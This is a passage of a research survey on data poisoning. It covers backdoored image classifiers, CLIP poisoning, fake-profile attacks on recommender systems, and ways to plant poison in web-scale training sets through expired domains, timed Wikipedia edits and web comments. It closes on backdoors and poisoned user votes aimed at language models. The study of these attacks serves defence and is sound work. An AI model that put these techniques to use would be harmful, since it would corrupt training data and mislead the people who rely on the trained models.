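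Gu and colleagues first added marked copies of handwritten digits to a training set, with labels of their choice. The mark, or trigger, could be as small as one bright pixel in a corner. They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another, and each time the trained network gave the attacker's label for at least 99.91% of marked images. Its error rate on ordinary digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. For some attacks they had to adjust the training settings, which an outsider who only contributes data could not do. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training data, but that is a high share for an outsider to contribute.

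Gu and colleagues poisoned a detector of US traffic signs so that it would read stop signs with a small sticker as speed limit signs. Depending on the sticker, it misread between 90% and 94% of marked stop signs. Its accuracy on signs without stickers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector, so a user's test would have raised little suspicion. The researchers also put a sticker on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

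The researchers found groups of artificial neurons in the network that were active only when the trigger was present. Some of these neurons still responded to the trigger after the researchers retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs. Accuracy on Swedish signs was 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it.

An attacker who can only add labelled data can also plant a backdoor. Shafahi and colleagues cite a 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues that needed around 50 training examples. In their 2026 comparison, Khan and Abusaqer put a small patch on 5% to 20% of the training images and relabelled them. The attack succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time across the three classifiers. Accuracy on unpatched digits changed by at most slightly more than 1 percentage point.

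A classifier that resists label noise can still be easy to backdoor. The random forest that flipped labels had barely affected was among the easiest to backdoor, with success rates of 99% to 100%. This is probably because random flips conflict with each other and with the clean data, so the trees' votes can cancel them out. The backdoor images all pair the same patch with the same label, and no clean image contradicts that pairing.

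Researchers now also study backdoors at far lower poison rates. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) tests its attack at a default rate of 0.01%, or five images in CIFAR-10. In its white-box setting, the attacker optimises the trigger on the victim's own data and type of network. Other work targets security products. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) attacks systems that check whether a camera is seeing a live person or, for example, a photograph. The poisoned detectors could accept a fake face as live, though some detection methods were more vulnerable than others.

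Clean-label backdoors such as Narcissus leave labels unchanged and alter only images that already belong to the class the trigger should produce, so the size of that class also limits how many images an attacker can poison. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a review of research on backdoor defences, that poisoning every image in one of CIFAR-100's 100 classes poisons only 1% of the training data. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the maximum would be about 0.1%.

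### When the set-up changes

In each of these experiments, the researchers chose their own network, dataset and training settings. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how much the results depended on such choices. They first reproduced four attacks under roughly the original conditions, with success rates between 69% and 92%, and then changed one condition at a time.

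Data augmentation, a routine step that adds randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images to training, cut the success rate of feature collision, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, from 92% to 51%. It cut the success rate of the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poison images in feature space, from 88% to 19%. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time if someone mirrored the target image after the attacker had computed the poison. An attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a particular car would have a similar problem, because the camera will never take exactly the photo the attacker planned for.

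Some clean-label attacks also altered images more visibly than their name suggests. One distorted a picture of a cat until it was unrecognisable. Lowering the limit on how much each pixel could change weakened every attack.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set up a standard benchmark with a common limit on pixel changes, random targets and ordinary training methods. The attacker could poison up to 25 of 2,500 images in tests with a pretrained network, and add up to 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10 in tests of training from scratch. Both limits are poison rates of about 1%.

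| Attack | Success in the original set-up | Pretrained network, known to the attacker | Pretrained network, unknown to the attacker | Trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope, a later version | not reproduced | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
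| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | not reproduced | not tested | not tested | 26% |

An outsider's biggest obstacle is not knowing the network. Different networks assign different features to the same image, so a poison image that lies next to the target in one network may be far from it in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), which introduced the convex polytope attack, tried to solve this by computing the poison against several networks at once. On the benchmark, where the attacker had only one network, the attack failed 93% of the time against networks the attacker hadn't seen.

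Unlike the other attacks, gradient matching had some success against models trained from scratch. It doesn't rely on placing the poison next to the target in feature space, which changes during training. Its 26% success rate would be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it is far below the rates that made the earlier attacks famous.

We can infer little from these results about backdoors that rely on changed labels, because the benchmark left them out. Such attacks don't need images finely tuned to a particular network, and Khan and Abusaqer used the same patch successfully on three very different classifiers. The fragility is mainly a problem for clean-label attacks, where the attacker can't control the labels and has to compensate with precise calculation.

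Later research has done surprisingly little to test these attacks under realistic conditions. Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. The five most frequently tested attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier. In over 3,000 of their own experiments, Abad and colleagues found that the performance of defences on small datasets did not carry over to ImageNet. There is therefore much less evidence on newer attacks against large classifiers than on how old attacks behave on small images.

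### Image-text models

Models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from images and captions collected from the web. One network converts images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and another does the same for text. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify an image, the model compares the image's embedding with those of short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

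Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models of this kind with far lower poison rates than earlier work on classifiers had needed. They trained 32 models on 3 million captioned images with a few planted pairs, each a chosen image with a false caption. Three pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, were enough to make the model put the image into the attacker's class 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 pairs worked 20% of the time. A backdoor needed 300 images, or 0.01%, to succeed 50% of the time. Earlier clean-label attacks had needed about 1% on average, which Carlini and Terzis considered unrealistic for CLIP because it would have required altering a million images or more.

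The main reason is that nobody reviews the captions. The caption acts as the label, so whoever posts an image also chooses its label. An attacker can pair the target image with a false description, while Shafahi and colleagues had to disguise the target's features inside another picture. The difference between 1% and 0.0001% is therefore partly due to their task being harder. It is still a fair comparison of what an outsider can do, since human reviewers would probably have caught the false label in a curated dataset. Developers do run automatic cleaning, for instance to remove duplicate images, but these tools are meant to catch accidental errors, and an attacker can defeat them by making small changes to each copy.

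The attack has a difficulty that ordinary classifiers don't present, because training on a false pair can move the image's embedding towards the caption's or the caption's towards the image's, and only the first helps the attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the image with many different captions about the same class, which makes moving the one image embedding easier than moving all the caption embeddings.

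They also varied the size of the dataset and the model. With 300 poison samples, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million images. With 75, it stayed strong in datasets of up to about a million images and weakened in larger ones. Up to some limit, the number of poison samples mattered more than their share of the dataset, as Souly and colleagues later found for language models. Larger models were easier to attack. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked with 5 million, and worked consistently with 30 million.

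All of these models were small by current standards, and researchers tested the targeted attack on the exact image the attacker had planted. A different photo of the same object might not be affected, just as mirroring the target defeated feature collision. A backdoor avoids this problem because it applies to any image with the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) still uses this threat model unchanged and describes images as generally more practical to poison than text in web-scale datasets. The backdoor required poisoning 0.01% of the training data. An outsider could have controlled the same share of LAION-400M, a public image-text dataset, by buying expired web domains, according to later work by Carlini and colleagues that *SAGE* cites.

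## How are recommender systems poisoned?

Most recommender systems rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from what other people have rated, clicked or bought. The method needs no information about the items themselves. If people who share someone's taste in films liked a film that person hasn't seen, the system recommends it.

A recommender system learns from strangers' opinions, so its operator can't easily refuse their data. Those opinions also have no right answer to be checked against. A reviewer can see that a picture of a 7 labeled 1 is wrong, but someone who gives a dull film five stars may like it. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that operators of such open systems can't readily distinguish attackers from ordinary users.

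Attackers usually poison a recommender system by adding fake user profiles, each with its own ratings or clicks. Researchers call this a shilling attack. A "push" attack promotes an item, and a "nuke" attack demotes one.

### A small worked example

Suppose a film site has three genuine users. Ana hasn't seen films D, E or T, and the site will recommend one of them to her. An attacker wants the site to recommend T, which only Ben has rated.

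| User | A | B | C | D | E | T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Cara | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| Each fake profile | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, studied a common method that predicts user u's rating of item i as

p(u,i) = r̄_u + Σ w(u,v) · (r(v,i) − r̄_v) / Σ |w(u,v)|

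The sums run over other users v who have rated the item. r̄_v is user v's average rating, and w(u,v) measures how closely two users' ratings agree, here by their correlation on films both have rated. Everyone in the table correlates perfectly with Ana, so each weight is 1. Ben and Cara both rated D one point above their own average of 3. Ana's average is also 3, so the system predicts that she would give D a 4. Ben rated T one point below his average, so the prediction for T is 2.

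Each fake profile copies the films' average ratings, rounded to whole stars, and gives T five stars.

| Fake profiles | Prediction for D | Prediction for E | Prediction for T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.83 | 2.50 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 3.70 | 2.50 | 3.88 |

With three fake profiles, T becomes Ana's top recommendation. This is easy because only one genuine rating counters the fake ones. If the site had ten users like Ben, the attacker would need 21 fake profiles.

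### Hand-made profiles

Lam and Riedl tried this on 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, their research group's film recommendation site. They promoted 22 films at once. Their "random" profiles rated every other film around the site's overall average of 3.6, which an attacker could estimate from a sample of ratings. Their "average" profiles rated each film around its own average, as in the example above. That takes more knowledge, but many sites publish these averages.

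They measured how many of the 22 films appeared in a user's top 40, because half of all searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 results.

| Fake profiles | User-based system | Item-based system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 25 random | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 random | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 25 average | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 average | 11.5 | 0.5 |

The user-based system counted only the 20 most similar users who had rated a film, so an attacker with 25 accounts had enough to fill every place.

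An item-based system compares items instead of users. It predicts Ana's rating of T by averaging her own ratings of similar films, where two films are similar if the same people rated them in similar ways. Because the average includes only Ana's ratings, a fake profile can affect it only by changing which films count as similar, which probably explains the much weaker effect. When Lam and Riedl used random profiles to try to make the item-based system recommend the target films less often, it recommended them more often, and they couldn't fully explain why.

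The 100 fake accounts were only 1.3% of all users, but they supplied about a quarter of all ratings in the poisoned data. Each gave the promoted films top marks and rated every other film too. Lam and Riedl had them rate everything because the system gave little weight to users with few films in common. They weren't trying to hide the attack, and an account with 3,404 ratings would have been easy to spot when the average genuine user had rated 134 films.

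A later type of fake profile, the bandwagon profile, only requires the attacker to know which items are popular. It gives top ratings to the target and to a few items that almost everyone knows, so it overlaps with many genuine users. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005), Mobasher and colleagues studied attacks on item-based systems, which had seemed safer. One approach, the segment attack, aims at people with a particular taste. To promote a new horror film, the fake profiles give high ratings to it and to well-known horror films, and low ratings to everything else. The new film then looks similar to the well-known ones, and the system recommends it to horror fans.

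### Computed profiles

Matrix factorisation, a widely used form of collaborative filtering, describes each user by a short list of numbers and each item by another. It predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training finds the lists that best reproduce the known ratings. Fake ratings shift the items' lists, which changes the predictions for genuine users.

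In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) computed fake profiles with the bilevel approach described earlier in this report. The attacker can add a limited number of users, each of whom rates a limited number of items. To promote an item, the attacker maximises its total predicted rating across all genuine users. The attacker can also penalise changes to other predictions to leave fewer traces.

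For each extra point in a fake rating, the item's list changes by approximately

(λI + Σ uuᵀ)⁻¹ ũ

where ũ is the fake user's list, λ controls a penalty on large numbers, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the lists u of everyone who rated the item. Suppose that each list contains a single number, that this number is 1 for every user, and that λ is 1. If the item has 10 ratings, including the fake one, the change is 1/11, or about 0.09. If it has 1,000, the change is about 0.001. An obscure item is therefore much easier to move, as in the film example.

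Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. In tests on MovieLens, their fake profiles did more damage than random ones, but the fake users' choice of films was abnormal enough for a standard statistical test to detect. A second version stayed closer to the average and spread of genuine ratings for each film. It was slightly less effective, but the same test no longer found a difference between fake and genuine users, although a different test might have.

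*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) describes an attack that uses fake ratings to get an item into users' top recommendations. Raising the item's predicted rating does little for a seller if it still ranks too low to be recommended. The attack uses an influence function, which estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it. This identifies the genuine users with the most influence on recommendations, and the fake ratings are then optimised for that smaller group. The attacker needs ratings data and must know that the system uses matrix factorisation.

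This knowledge matters because an attack computed for one kind of recommender may do little against another. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks using Amazon data on musical instruments, with 1,429 users and 900 products. About 43 fake accounts, equal to 3% of the users, promoted one product. One of the attacks, from *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021), was designed for neural networks. The table gives the share of users who had the product in their top 10.

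| Fake profiles | Matrix factorisation | Neural network | Graph-based network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 26% | 15% | 6% |
| Bandwagon | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| Computed for matrix factorisation (Li and colleagues) | 39% | 16% | 9% |
| Computed for neural networks | 44% | 25% | 15% |
| With generated reviews (Yang and colleagues) | 63% | 42% | 26% |

Li and colleagues' profiles clearly outperformed hand-made ones against matrix factorisation, but outperformed them by only one to three percentage points against the two neural systems.

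Yang and colleagues' own method starts from genuine users' profiles, adjusts the ratings and uses a language model to write a matching review for each rating. A substitute recommender, which uses the text of reviews, estimates how well the altered profiles promote the product. A separate network classifies profiles as genuine or altered, and the method uses both results to improve the ratings. The three systems in the table use only ratings, so the reviews can benefit the attack only indirectly, through the ratings that the substitute helped to choose.

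Some recommenders do use reviews, and against one of these, about seven fake accounts put the product in the top 10 for 33% of users. With the same share of fake accounts, the figure was only 8% on data from Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses. These results are for an attacker who has all the training data, but with half of it the method still reached 58% against matrix factorisation.

### Linking the target to another item

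Many online shops show a list of products that customers also viewed, which the site can produce by counting how often people visit two items together. An attacker can raise that count by repeatedly visiting a popular product and then the target. Suppose the page for a popular camera lists five accessories, and the fifth has 200 joint visits. To replace it with an accessory that has 20, the attacker needs to add 181. The attacker doesn't need anyone's ratings, since the lists on the site show which items to compete with.

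Yang, Gong and Cai carried out co-visitation attacks against YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp in 2017, as Mao, Wang and colleagues note in *IndirectAD* (2025). The attack in *IndirectAD* applies a similar idea to systems that base recommendations on users' histories. If the target item doesn't suit the intended audience, the attacker picks another item that is easier to promote to them. The fake profiles contain both items, so promoting the easier one also helps promote the target.

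The attacker in *IndirectAD* doesn't know the victim's algorithm but has part of its data and uses it to train a substitute model. On Amazon data with 21,965 readers and 20,679 books, ten fake accounts placed a book in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of a group of readers with similar tastes and 0.40% of a randomly chosen group. An earlier attack with the same number of accounts reached 0% of the group with similar tastes.

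The effects are small. The percentages for the similar group are all multiples of 1/1,050, which is consistent with a group of about 1,050 people. If so, ten fake accounts got the book shown to twelve people.

Results also varied between runs. In another test on a random group, the earlier attack reached 0.31% rather than zero. On MovieLens, three fake accounts raised a film's share from 5.4% to 6.5%, but the unpoisoned figure differed by almost half a percentage point between two tests. The book results are better evidence that the attack works, since almost nobody saw the book without the attack.

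Pairing items has a much larger effect in generative recommenders, a newer design that some short-video platforms already use. These systems give each item a short code made of tokens. A network takes the codes of the items in someone's history and generates the code of the next item, much as a language model continues a text.

In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) added fake user histories in which a popular item comes immediately before the target. The popular item becomes a backdoor trigger, which genuine users supply by viewing or buying it. The attacker can browse the catalogue and ask the recommender for suggestions, but has no access to its parameters, its item codes or genuine users' histories.

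Zhang and colleagues first tried histories of random items that ended in the target. On Amazon data about industrial products, with a poison rate of 1%, these increased the target's appearances in the top 10 by only 0.1 percentage points. When they inserted the popular item just before the target, the increase was 43.3 points. The full method also chooses the earlier items in the history, favouring those that the system recommends often and already tends to follow with the popular item. With this method the increase was 52.4 points, so most of it came from placing the popular item just before the target.

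The choice of earlier items mattered more at a poison rate of 0.5%.

| Data | Best alternative attack | AlignPoison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial products | 22.7 points | 36.7 points |
| Office products | 15.0 points | 21.5 points |
| Short videos | 11.3 points | 23.2 points |

An attacker limited to 100 requests to the recommender still achieved 22.5 points on the short videos. Small differences between methods may not mean much, because doubling the amount of poison sometimes weakened the simpler attacks, in one case from 11.5 points to 5.0.

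Every history in these tests ended with the popular item. On a real platform, the number of people affected would depend on how many had just viewed or bought it. Recommendations for other users stayed about as accurate as before, which helps the attacker avoid notice.

### Detecting fake profiles

An operator who monitors only overall accuracy will probably miss a push attack. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, the average error of predicted ratings never rose by more than 0.023 points on the five-point scale, even when the promoted films filled more than a quarter of a user's top 40.

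Detectors therefore check accounts for signs such as far too many ratings, or ratings that follow the averages too closely. Comparing accounts can reveal more, because an attacker usually creates several for the same purpose. *Shilling Attack Detection* finds clusters of profiles using their filler ratings, which make a fake account look like an ordinary user's. Fraudulent action propagation starts from a few suspicious accounts and spreads the suspicion to others through the items they have in common.

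Attackers have adapted to each kind of check. Generated reviews give a fake account a plausible reason for its ratings. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) also gives accounts attributes such as age or occupation, taken from genuine users, and generates ratings to match. Other attacks affect only one group of users. *Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did this when only 0.1% of users were malicious, promoting items to a chosen subgroup. But its attackers sent false model updates from users' devices, so this is not data poisoning as defined here.

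When Zhang and colleagues set the propagation detector to wrongly flag 1% of genuine users, it caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones, which is hardly better than picking accounts at random. Mao and colleagues tested the same method by measuring the probability that a fake account looks more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The highest value was 0.22, so the detector usually ranked fake accounts as less suspicious than genuine ones. This is bad for a defender who trusts the score, but the fake accounts were still distinguishable, since reversing the score would have given at least 0.78.

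A simple check on which items appear together did better against *IndirectAD*, scoring 0.72, because the fake profiles all contained the same pair of items. Including the pair in only 30% of the fake profiles made them harder to detect, lowering the score to 0.61, but it also reduced the share of users who saw the book from 0.74% to 0.40%.

When fake accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag more genuine accounts than fake ones. Suppose 500 of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine users. It will flag 450 fake accounts and almost 10,000 genuine ones. The operator can't just delete every flagged account, but it could ignore their ratings or ask for proof that they belong to real people.

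The evidence that newer profiles look genuine is also limited. Yang and colleagues plotted fake and genuine profiles together and measured how natural the reviews sounded, but didn't test the profiles against an independent detector that uses reviews. They argued that existing detectors were inadequate because they were built for ratings alone.

### What public datasets leave out

Nearly all of these numbers come from frozen datasets. Researchers add the fake profiles, train a recommender and count how often it recommends the target. The datasets are small, and a top-10 list from a catalogue of 900 products covers more than 1% of the catalogue. Researchers also usually fix the share of fake accounts, not their number, so we can't tell from these results whether ten accounts would achieve anything on a platform a thousand times larger.

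Commercial platforms have information that the public datasets lack, such as when an account was created, which device and payment method it uses, and whether its activity follows a normal daily rhythm. Mao and colleagues warn against treating their results as direct evidence about large commercial platforms, because a real attacker would also have to pay for accounts and get past bot and fraud detection. Faking a purchase costs more than faking a rating, so giving purchases more weight makes a recommender more expensive to poison.

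The co-visitation attacks on YouTube and other sites are better evidence that commercial systems can be manipulated, because researchers tested them on live sites. But they date from 2017 and targeted recommendations based on which items people visit together, so we can't infer from them how well those sites would resist attacks today.

Continual retraining could help either the attacker or the operator. New genuine ratings dilute the fake ones, and once the operator removes a fake account, the next round of training can undo its direct effect. But a promoted item also attracts genuine clicks and purchases, which remain in the data after the fake accounts are gone. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people shifted their own ratings towards manipulated predictions. Genuine users could therefore keep promoting the item without knowing they had been deceived.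 An experiment that trains the recommender only once can't measure these effects of retraining.

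## How does poisoned content reach web-scale training sets?

Most of the attacks described so far begin with the poison already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get it there without guessing which parts of the web a developer will collect. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes content after a dataset has listed it. In frontrunning, an attacker edits a site just before a scheduled snapshot.

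### Images that change after a dataset lists them

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a label or caption, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users download the images from the original sites, so they may receive different pictures from the ones the maintainer saw.

Website owners rent their domain names. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put new images at the old addresses. In May and August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. The last column of the table gives the minimum share of images an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

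| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
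| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day it was released and found that an attacker could already buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains collected first to expire.

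For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,800 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. The price per image rises after the cheapest ones are bought, but $1,000 would still have bought control of at least 204,000 images at no more than half a cent each.

Buying a domain helps an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To measure this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each one with an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. By that standard, they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. CC-3M had at least 29 a month and LAION-400M at least 10. People rarely downloaded the billion-image datasets in full, mostly because they used smaller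 subsets.

The attacker in this scenario controls the picture but not the caption, which is fixed in the published list. Carlini and Terzis had assumed the attacker controlled both. To test the new scenario, Carlini and colleagues chose ten object classes and, for each, found 1,000 captions in LAION-400M that mentioned the class and belonged to images on domains an attacker could buy. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced each set of 1,000 images with a single unrelated picture. A model trained on this copy assigned 60% of these pictures to the class mentioned in their captions, although each set was only 0.00025% of the data. In a similar test, a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion labeled harmless pictures as unsafe 90% of the time. Each test used only ten target pictures, so the percentages are rough.

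After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and the four LAION sets) began publishing a cryptographic hash for each image. A hash is computed from a file's exact contents, so a downloader can use it to detect and discard any image that has changed. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

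But LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional, because checking them also discards images that a site has only resized. Three more datasets came out without hashes in 2023, after the first version of the paper. Carlini and colleagues searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already used this route and found none.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia produced twice a month for the English edition at the time of the study. A false edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the site a minute later.

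The program copied articles in a fixed order and at a fairly steady speed, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the starting times. An article copied nine hours into one snapshot would therefore be copied about nine hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within 30 minutes. Their estimates of when the program had actually copied each article could also be off by about 30 minutes, so they assumed that an attacker's prediction would be off by up to an hour. Around 32% of the reversions in their data came more than an hour after the edit.

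A malicious edit gets into the snapshot only if it is made beforehand and hasn't been undone by the time the snapshot is taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated the chance of this for each article and chose the timing that gave the highest average across articles, which was 6.5%.

The 6.5% estimate is cautious in some ways, because it assumes the least favourable plausible copying time for the attacker and only one attempt per article, but it ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia imposes on suspicious accounts. Getting 250 altered articles into a snapshot would take around 3,800 edits in about a day, which editors would probably notice. The estimate is therefore more useful as the chance that a single edit reaches the snapshot than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could realistically poison.

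Smaller editions of Wikipedia can be easier to poison because they take less time to copy, which makes the timing of the copy easier to predict. Of the 35 non-English editions that Carlini and colleagues studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They calculated all these figures from past edit records and didn't edit any articles themselves. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot until editors had reviewed recent changes, but they don't report that Wikimedia adopted either.

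Wikipedia also makes up much less of the training data than it once did. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Words and documents aren't directly comparable, but an attacker limited to Wikipedia can now poison only a tiny share of the data.

### Comments on other people's websites

Graf and colleagues looked at the rest of the web and estimated how likely a poisoned comment is to end up in a training set. Their method, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

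P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Text extraction turns a web page into plain text and drops menus and other clutter. The filters are those used for Dolma 3. The first set checks for problems such as unsuitable length, repetition and blocked addresses, and 28.8% of the pages passed. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English text, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a program that scores quality. About 5.5% of the pages passed all three stages.

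At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents (the number Souly and colleagues used) into the training set. This count includes pages without comments, which the attacker could skip. Among pages with comments, about 4% of planted comments survive (0.719 × 0.055), so getting 250 of them into the training set would take about 6,300 comments.

That lower figure depends on generous assumptions. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites and simulated the attack by replacing existing comments in stored copies of web pages. The simulated comments never had to get past a moderator or spam filter, and the crawler had already collected every page. A real attacker would have to post on pages that a later crawl happens to visit. Many sites also require an account, and in one count only about 23% of pages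 with comments had a form open to everyone. The companies that train the largest models may also use different crawlers and stricter filters.

It's also unclear whether 250 comments would have the same effect as 250 documents. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 would contain about 9,400 words, while the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted contained 420,000 tokens.

Still, the filters would have removed most of the pages in the simulation even without the poison. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, compared with 5.5% after they added poison. The filters evaluate whole pages, so a short comment rarely changes the result. Graf and colleagues also had a language model reword the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but survival didn't increase significantly, probably for the same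 reason.

To poison 0.13% of Common Crawl, an attacker would have to post on every page with comments in the crawl. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more data than all of Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. A much smaller campaign is a more realistic threat.

Advertisements failed as a route into training sets, even though an advertiser can place text on thousands of sites without their owners' approval. Common Crawl saves a page's code without running it, and most online ads load only when the code runs. Among more than a million ad slots, Graf and colleagues found no text ads, and almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the ads appeared, but usually inside separate frames that text extraction can't read. A few slots contained readable text, but advertisers hadn't written any of it.

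### What filtering and rewriting leave behind

Some website owners who oppose AI use "tarpits", programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Others serve crawlers text or code with deliberate mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three such tools and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public training set for language models. The FineWeb page confirms that planted pages can get through real crawling and filtering, but one page is far too little to suggest that any model was affected.

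Zhang and colleagues also ran the tools' output through public curation pipelines. One tool produced code samples, 66.5% of which contained invented facts, broken logic or misused software functions, but 93.6% of its output passed a standard pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. A small change in punctuation raised the tarpit text's pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. The pipelines check whether a document looks like normal text or code, so a well-formatted false statement has a good chance of passing.

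Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed all the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted content | Survived rewriting |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger followed by garbled text | 1.2% |
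| Trigger followed by a repeat of the question | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 65.3% |

The rewriting model keeps a paragraph's meaning and removes whatever looks like noise, including most triggers, which are usually meaningless strings. The harmful answers in the third row survived 70% of the time, but the backdoor does not work without its trigger. About two thirds of the false claims written in ordinary sentences remained, because they are part of the meaning that the model keeps.

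Combined with the earlier estimate, this would raise the number of comments needed for 250 surviving claims from about 6,300 to 9,700, so rewriting is only a minor obstacle to propaganda. It is a serious obstacle to crude backdoors that use garbled text, which would need over 500,000 comments.

### Votes and shared datasets

An attacker can also target post-training. Many chatbots let users vote answers up or down, and developers may use those votes to train the next version. Earlier attacks on this kind of data usually assumed that the attacker could write both the question and the answer, but a normal user can only write the question and vote on the model's reply.

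Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that this can be enough. One of the training methods they tested minimises

loss = 1 − σ(f · β · [r(x, y) − z₀])

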